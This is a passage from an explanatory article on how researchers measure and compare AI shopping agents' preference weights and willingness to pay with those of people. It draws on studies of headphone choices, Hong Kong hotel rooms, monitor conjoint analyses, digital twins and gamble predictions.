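A search log is most useful for ruling out explanations of a choice. An agent that never opened the battery lives can't have compared them, although it may have guessed them from the prices. The log can also explain a weight near zero, for example if the agent never scrolled down to the price. The researcher can test that explanation by showing the agent every value at once and checking whether the weight rises. But opening a value doesn't prove that it affected the choice. If an agent opens both prices and ratings but always takes the better-rated headphones, the researcher still needs diagnostic pairs to identify its rule.

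A shopping version of the prize game could hide the prices, ratings and battery lives of real products and let the agent decide how much each attribute matters. The researcher should run it at several lookup costs, including zero, because charging for lookups may itself lead an agent to use a simpler rule. The results would apply most directly to agents that open a separate page for each product, and less to agents that receive a complete table.

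Reported weights can suggest which attributes to test, including some the researcher had overlooked. To use them as measurements, the researcher should collect them in separate conversations, state the range of each attribute, and use them to predict choices left out of the analysis. They add nothing if they predict no better than equal weights, but if they predict almost as well as the fitted weights, they may be an easier substitute for that agent and that kind of product. The researcher has to repeat the check for each new model, since the Qwen3 models made equally good choices while their reports ranged from accurate to reversed.

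A single stated reason should never be used as a measure of an attribute's weight, because it doesn't show how much the attribute mattered and it depends on how far apart the two options are. It is least reliable in close choices, which are the ones that determine the exchange rate between attributes. A question about attributes also leaves out every other influence. If an agent chose the first pair of headphones on the page because it came first, it would still have to answer with price, rating or battery life.

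## Comparing the weights with those of people

Suppose an agent's choices show that it values an extra star of customer rating at $80. Whether that is high or low depends on what people would pay, which varies from person to person. Researchers therefore have to decide which people to compare the agent with, and how to distinguish differences in priorities from differences in how consistently the agent and people choose.

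### Choosing the reference

The most direct way to compare the weights is to give people the same choices as the model, as Cherep and colleagues did with products from their web shop. Because the products, prices and wording are identical, any difference in the results comes from the choosers. But the results describe only the people who took part, and paid participants may choose less carefully than shoppers spending their own money.

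Published estimates take less work to use because someone else has already collected the data. They can show whether a model's figure is plausible in size, such as a few hundred Hong Kong dollars for a better hotel view rather than tens of thousands. They are a poor guide to smaller differences because the people, the year and the options rarely match. Some also lack the data needed to calculate an exchange rate. Cherep and colleagues cite a field experiment on the furniture site Wayfair in which an extra half star raised sales by about 5%, but converting that half star into money would also require the effect of price on the same sales. A theory, such as the one Sun and colleagues used to predict how context affects people, is an even less precise reference.

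When an agent shops for one person, its weights should be compared with that person's rather than the average user's. Suppose half of an agent's users would pay $20 for an extra star and the other half would pay $140. An agent that matches their average of $80 would always buy headphones B, which cost $20 more than A and have 0.4 stars more. But the half who value a star at $20 would pay only $8 for that difference, so they would want A.

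### Why a larger effect may not be a larger weight

Studies often report how many percentage points an advantage adds to the probability of choosing a product. That number depends on the noise in the choices as well as on the weights. The two choosers below follow a conditional logit. Each decides between two pairs of headphones at the same price, one rated 0.1 stars higher than the other. The second chooser's weights are eight times as large as the first's.

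| Chooser | Weight per dollar | Weight per star | Utility difference | Picks the better-rated pair | Effect of the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | −0.05 | 4 | 0.4 | 60% | 20 points |
| Consistent | −0.40 | 32 | 3.2 | 96% | 92 points |

Both choosers value a star at $80, so each would pay $8 for the extra 0.1 stars. But someone who looked only at the effects would conclude that the consistent chooser cares more than four times as much about ratings.

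Averaging over people with opposite priorities causes a different problem. Suppose half of a group cares mostly about price, with weights of −0.2 per dollar and 2.5 per star, and the other half cares mostly about ratings, with weights of −0.05 and 10. Both halves choose between pairs of products that differ by $20 and 0.4 stars. In half the pairs the better-rated product costs more, as with A and B, and in the rest it costs less.

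| Shoppers | Value of a star | Pick B over A | Effect of a lower price | Effect of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-minded half | $12.50 | 5% | 95 points | 4 points |
| Rating-minded half | $200 | 95% | 4 points | 95 points |
| Average of both | – | 50% | 49 points | 49 points |

Everyone in this group has a clear preference between A and B, but their pooled choices split evenly. A model with a fixed prompt is a single chooser, so its effects do not shrink through pooling. It would look extreme next to the group average even if every individual in the group were just as extreme.

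#### The human baseline in ABxLab

Both problems affect the human baseline in ABxLab, where the effects of a higher rating (5 points) and a lower price (9.4 points) were not statistically significant. Cherep and colleagues also averaged the effects of order, rating, price and product claims, and got about 7 points for people, 13 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the least responsive model, and 31 for Claude Sonnet 4, the most responsive. They conclude that agents are often three to ten times as susceptible as people, or more.

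Part of that difference may arise because people's choices are noisier. GPT-4o Mini's effects were about four times as large as people's for both rating and price, which is roughly what we would expect if it had the same priorities as people but chose with less noise. The results for the reasoning model o3 are harder to explain this way, because its rating effect was more than 15 times as large as people's but its price effect was only 1.6 times as large.

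Even that contrast is uncertain, because the human figures are imprecise. The human estimate for price, 9.4 points, is not significant at the 5% level, so its 95% interval runs from zero or below to about 19 points or more. The data are therefore consistent with people responding to price as strongly as o3 did.

A mixture of price-minded and rating-minded people can't be the main reason for such small effects. In the example above, the two average effects add up to 99 points, while in ABxLab they add up to 14. Other things must have driven most of the human choices. Some people may have answered carelessly, and some may have taken a higher price as a sign of quality, which would cancel out others' preference for the cheaper product. The products also differed in ways the analysis did not measure. One pair consisted of noise-cancelling headphones and a headset for office calls, and a person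 who needs one has little use for the other. A single average for 30 people can't separate these explanations.

### Hotel rooms in Hong Kong

Exchange rates avoid the noise problem, and one study reports them for both models and people. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues took seven attributes from an earlier survey of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. They paired the 480 possible rooms, one for each combination of attribute levels, into 240 choices. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro every pair in both orders at temperature zero. In the prompt, they told the model that the user relied on it for all decisions and asked for a one-letter answer.

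The researchers fitted a logit model to each run. They had first rescaled every attribute to a standard deviation (SD) of 1, so they had to undo that step to get an amount of money:

willingness to pay = (attribute coefficient / attribute SD) / (−price coefficient / price SD)

For GPT-4o, the coefficients were 3.72 for access to the hotel's club and −3.12 for price. The standard deviations were 0.5 for club access, which half the rooms had, and HK$566 for price. The formula therefore gives a value of about HK$1,350 a night for club access. The table shows all the estimates in Hong Kong dollars, first with the rooms in their original order and then with the order reversed.

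| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor view instead of city view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| Each higher floor | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| Free use of a smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
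| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

Reusens and colleagues describe a general overestimate, which holds for club access and free cancellation in every model and in both orders. Club access was worth 1.7 to 4.3 times as much to the models as to the guests, and free cancellation 3 to 13 times as much. But all three models valued the view less than the guests did, and Gemini's figures for the minibar and smartphone were close to the guests'. The models therefore differed from the guests in their priorities as well as in how much they would pay, since they would pay most for club access and the guests would pay most for the view.

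The raw coefficients would have been misleading. Gemini's coefficient for club access was about five times Llama's (9.94 against 1.94) because its choices were far more consistent, even though it would pay less than half as much for access. If two rooms differed only by HK$400 in price, the fitted coefficients imply that, leaving position bias aside, Llama would choose the cheaper one 70% to 76% of the time, GPT-4o 90% to 92%, and Gemini at least 99.9%.

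*Asymmetric preference in hotel room choice and implications on revenue management* (Masiero, Pan and Heo, 2016) is a later analysis of the same survey, and the guests' consistency can be estimated from its coefficients. They imply that an average guest would take the cheaper room 61% to 68% of the time. Llama's choices were therefore about as noisy as the guests', but Gemini's exchange rates for club access, the smartphone and cancellation were the closest to theirs. Comparing percentage-point effects could easily have made Llama look more humanlike than Gemini.

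#### How good the benchmark is

The guests' figures are averages from one four-star hotel in spring 2014. Student assistants approached guests in the lobby, and 808 guests each made six choices between rooms for a future stay. Adjusting for inflation since then makes little difference, raising the value of club access only from HK$437 to HK$515.

A larger difference is that the guests already had a room. Masiero and colleagues compared each option with the guest's current room and found that guests with a city view would pay HK$291 to gain a harbor view, while those with a harbor view would want HK$1,336 to give it up. For club access, the amounts were HK$290 to gain it and HK$594 to give it up. A user with no current room has nothing to give up, so the amounts for gains may be the fairer benchmark for a model choosing on that user's behalf. Compared with those amounts, Gemini's valuation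 of the harbor view, at HK$241 to HK$264, is close to the guests', but its overestimate of club access is larger than before.

The survey also described club access differently, listing it as a yes or no without the breakfast and cocktails that the prompts mentioned. Using the shorter description in the prompts roughly halved the models' valuations, which would put Gemini's near HK$400, slightly below the guests' figure. But the guests may have known what the club offered, so neither version of the prompt is an exact match.

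The models' estimates can also be compared with the hotel's own prices. According to Hotel Online's summary of the original survey, the hotel charged HK$400 extra for a harbor view, HK$980 for club access and HK$960 for a refundable booking. Every model's estimates for the view and the club were closer to these prices than to what the guests would pay, as were Llama's and GPT-4o's estimates for a refundable booking. The models may have learned what such extras usually cost rather than what they are worth to guests. This is a guess, and the hotel's club price also covered services that the hypothetical rooms lacked.

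Finally, individual guests differed widely from the averages. Masiero and colleagues grouped them by their reaction to price. For prices above what a guest was currently paying, the coefficient was −0.0008 per Hong Kong dollar in one group (30% of guests) and −0.0024 in another (55%). A guest in the first group would therefore pay three times as much for a harbor view as a guest in the second who liked it equally. So a model can be far from the average of HK$771 and still choose as many individual guests would. For this reason, Reusens and colleagues treat the human figures as a scale for interpreting the models' estimates, not as correct answers.

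#### Personas and past choices

Descriptions of the guest also inflated the value of attributes other than club access. When the guest was on a business trip at the company's expense, Gemini's value for the harbor view rose to HK$17,106, more than five times the price of the most expensive room. In the survey, business travelers would pay only about 25% more than leisure travelers on average.

The opposite description, a student traveling as cheaply as possible, made Llama and GPT-4o choose the cheaper room more than 95% of the time. This left few choices from which to estimate how the models weighed the other attributes, and some estimates turned negative. The researchers then combined the description with three past choices in which the student took the cheaper room.

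| Attribute (HK$) | Llama, student | Llama, student with past choices | GPT-4o, student | GPT-4o, student with past choices | Leisure guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor view | −22 | 582 | −20 | 77 | 726 |
| Club access | −190 | 181 | 160 | 243 | 411 |
| Minibar | 19 | 147 | 72 | −43 | 213 |
| Smartphone | 237 | 475 | 90 | 197 | 154 |
| Free cancellation | 414 | 164 | 370 | 129 | 115 |

Adding three examples of the student choosing the cheaper room raised most of the willingness-to-pay estimates and brought most of Llama's closer to those of leisure guests, even though the examples should have made the student look more careful with money. Perhaps they made the model respond more to features other than price. For the opposite combination, a business traveler who had always taken the more expensive room, Gemini's price coefficient was positive. A higher price in itself made Gemini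 more likely to choose a room, so willingness to pay could not be calculated.

Gemini's estimates were otherwise fairly stable and changed least when the researchers paraphrased the room descriptions or raised the temperature to 0.7, while Llama's changed most. Four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave no usable estimates because they chose by position or appeared to prefer higher prices. The results date from early 2026, and no one appears to have repeated the comparison with newer models.

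### Predicting particular people

A user's past writing might reveal more about their priorities than a one-line description. In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) built agents to imitate 200 Reddit users who discuss computer monitors, then used the agents in a conjoint analysis. Marketing researchers have used this kind of choice experiment since the 1970s. They divide a product into attributes with a few levels each, ask people to choose between combinations of levels, and estimate how much each level adds to the product's appeal.

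The researchers stored up to 1,000 of each user's posts and comments in a searchable database. When an agent faced a choice, the software retrieved the posts most relevant to the attributes, and GPT-5.1 answered as that user. The monitors differed in five attributes with two levels each, giving 32 possible monitors. The researchers selected a balanced set of 16 and paired each with its exact opposite to make 16 questions. Each of the 200 agents answered all 16, for a total of 3,200 choices.

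| Preferred level | Alternative | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| OLED panel | IPS Black panel | 0.774 |
| 4K resolution | 8K resolution | 0.688 |
| 34-inch screen | 27-inch screen | 0.484 |
| 240 Hz refresh rate | 120 Hz | 0.376 |
| Ultrawide shape | Standard shape | 0.033 (not significant) |

By these figures, an OLED panel is worth 1.6 times as much as the larger screen. The design had no price attribute, so it can't show what either is worth in money. The agents' preference for 4K over 8K suggests that they considered factors that were not in the questions, such as the powerful computer that an 8K screen needs.

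The coefficients also suggest position bias. When every monitor is paired with its exact opposite, a chooser that ignores position should have an intercept equal to minus half the sum of the coefficients. Under Xuan and colleagues' coding, that is 0.28, but the fitted intercept was 0.795. If the monitors always appeared in the same order, the agents favored one position by odds of about 1.7 to 1.

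To check the agents against real people, Xuan and colleagues found 163 posts in which a user had stated a preference between two levels, such as 1440p over 4K. Each agent saw only what its user had written before that post. The reported accuracy is 87.73%, although the paper's count of 149 correct answers out of 163 would be 91%. Either figure is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but if most monitor enthusiasts prefer OLED, an agent that knows nothing about the user could also score well. The paper gives no accuracy figure for agents without the posts, and none of the users answered the conjoint questions themselves. Correctly predicting that someone prefers OLED also doesn't show how much screen size they would give up for it.

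#### What personal information adds

Peng and colleagues compared digital twins with the people they imitate, across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, and included the missing baselines. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the answer scale. The correlation measures how well the twins captured which people gave higher answers than others.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
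|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the twins hundreds of a person's answers barely improved their accuracy over giving them a few demographic facts. The answers helped more in telling people apart, but the correlation was weak, at 0.2. The twins' estimates of group averages were about as accurate as a survey of eight to ten people. Most of the outcomes were not purchases, and *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) notes that little is known about how such twins perform in real marketing.

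In political science, models have also matched groups of people better than individuals. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six published conjoint studies with five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each simulated participant had the demographics of a real one and saw the same options. Every model chose each attribute level about as often as people did, but none matched individual people's choices well enough to pass the researchers' test.

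The effects usually had the same direction as in the human data, but the typical error in their size often exceeded 5 percentage points, as large as the median effect in such studies. Because these effects are changes in probability, a difference in noise between the models' choices and people's could alone produce the right directions and the wrong sizes. Comparing the ratios of the effects would help show whether the models' trade-offs were wrong too.

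#### Expecting people to be too rational

An agent that predicts people's choices also has to allow for how imperfectly people follow any rule. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2024 on 9,831 choices between gambles, each of which at least 15 people had made. They used expected value as the standard of rationality, which is the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of $10 has the same expected value as a certain $5.

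The models predicted which gamble a person would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with choosing the gamble of higher expected value, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. Reasoning made the choices GPT-4 Turbo predicted much more rational, raising their correlation with expected value from 0.41 to 0.93, but hardly more accurate, raising their correlation with people's actual choices from 0.60 to 0.64.

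Noise accounts for some of the gap between 0.94 and 0.48. With reasoning, the models gave one fixed answer to each problem, while the human data are the shares of people who chose each gamble. Even if everyone followed expected value, some randomness in their choices would keep the correlation from being perfect.

Liu and colleagues also asked models to infer people's preferences from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's, because people, like the model, assume that others choose rationally. A shopping agent that makes this assumption could treat a few careless purchases as firm evidence of what the user wants. The assumption might also explain why three past choices of expensive hotel rooms raised the models' valuations so much, though neither study tested that link.

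The tendency persisted into 2025, since Peng and colleagues list excessive rationality among the five main distortions in their GPT-4.1 twins. The newer evidence mostly concerns what models choose for themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering choose more rationally than those that do not. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted prospect theory, the standard psychological account of risky choice, to both models and people. The fitted choices correlated with the actual choices at 1.00 for GPT-5.1 and 0.67 for people.

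In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), people contributed less to a shared pot as the rounds went on, but models' contributions stayed level or rose. In November, *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that most models almost always chose by expected value, though Opus 5 often didn't. A model that chooses this way could still correctly predict that people don't. No one appears to have repeated the prediction test on current models.

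### A fair comparison

People and models should choose between the same new products, described in the same words and shown in both orders. The descriptions should include every relevant feature so that neither people nor models have to guess. If the prompt asks the model to choose for a typical customer, one group of people should do the same and another should choose for themselves, because a difference in the task could otherwise be mistaken for a difference in preferences.

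The analysis should estimate weights for each person. A mixed logit lets weights vary from person to person. With 300 people making 24 choices each, it can estimate the range of exchange rates, even though 24 choices provide little information about any one individual. The researcher can then report where the language model falls in that range. If the middle 80% of people value a star at $10 to $150, with a median of $40, a language model at $80 is above the typical person but not unusual.

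Noise should be reported separately from the exchange rates. One way to separate them is to fit two statistical models to the choices. The first gives the language model and a typical person the same exchange rates but different amounts of noise, and the second also lets their exchange rates differ. If the second predicts new choices no better, there is no evidence that their trade-offs differ. Repeating a few questions also shows how predictable people are. Someone who picks B with a probability of 80% gives the same answer twice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and even a perfect model of that person would predict a single choice correctly only 80% of the time.

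An agent that serves a particular user should be tested on whether it predicts choices it has not seen that user make. It should beat both a rule that always picks the most popular option and an agent that knows only the user's demographics. The size of its mistakes also matters, measured with the user's own exchange rate between stars and dollars. Buying headphones B for someone who values a star at $20 wastes $12, because the user pays $20 more for a rating advantage worth $8. Buying A for someone who values a star at $140 loses $36, because the user saves $20 but gives up a rating advantage worth $56.
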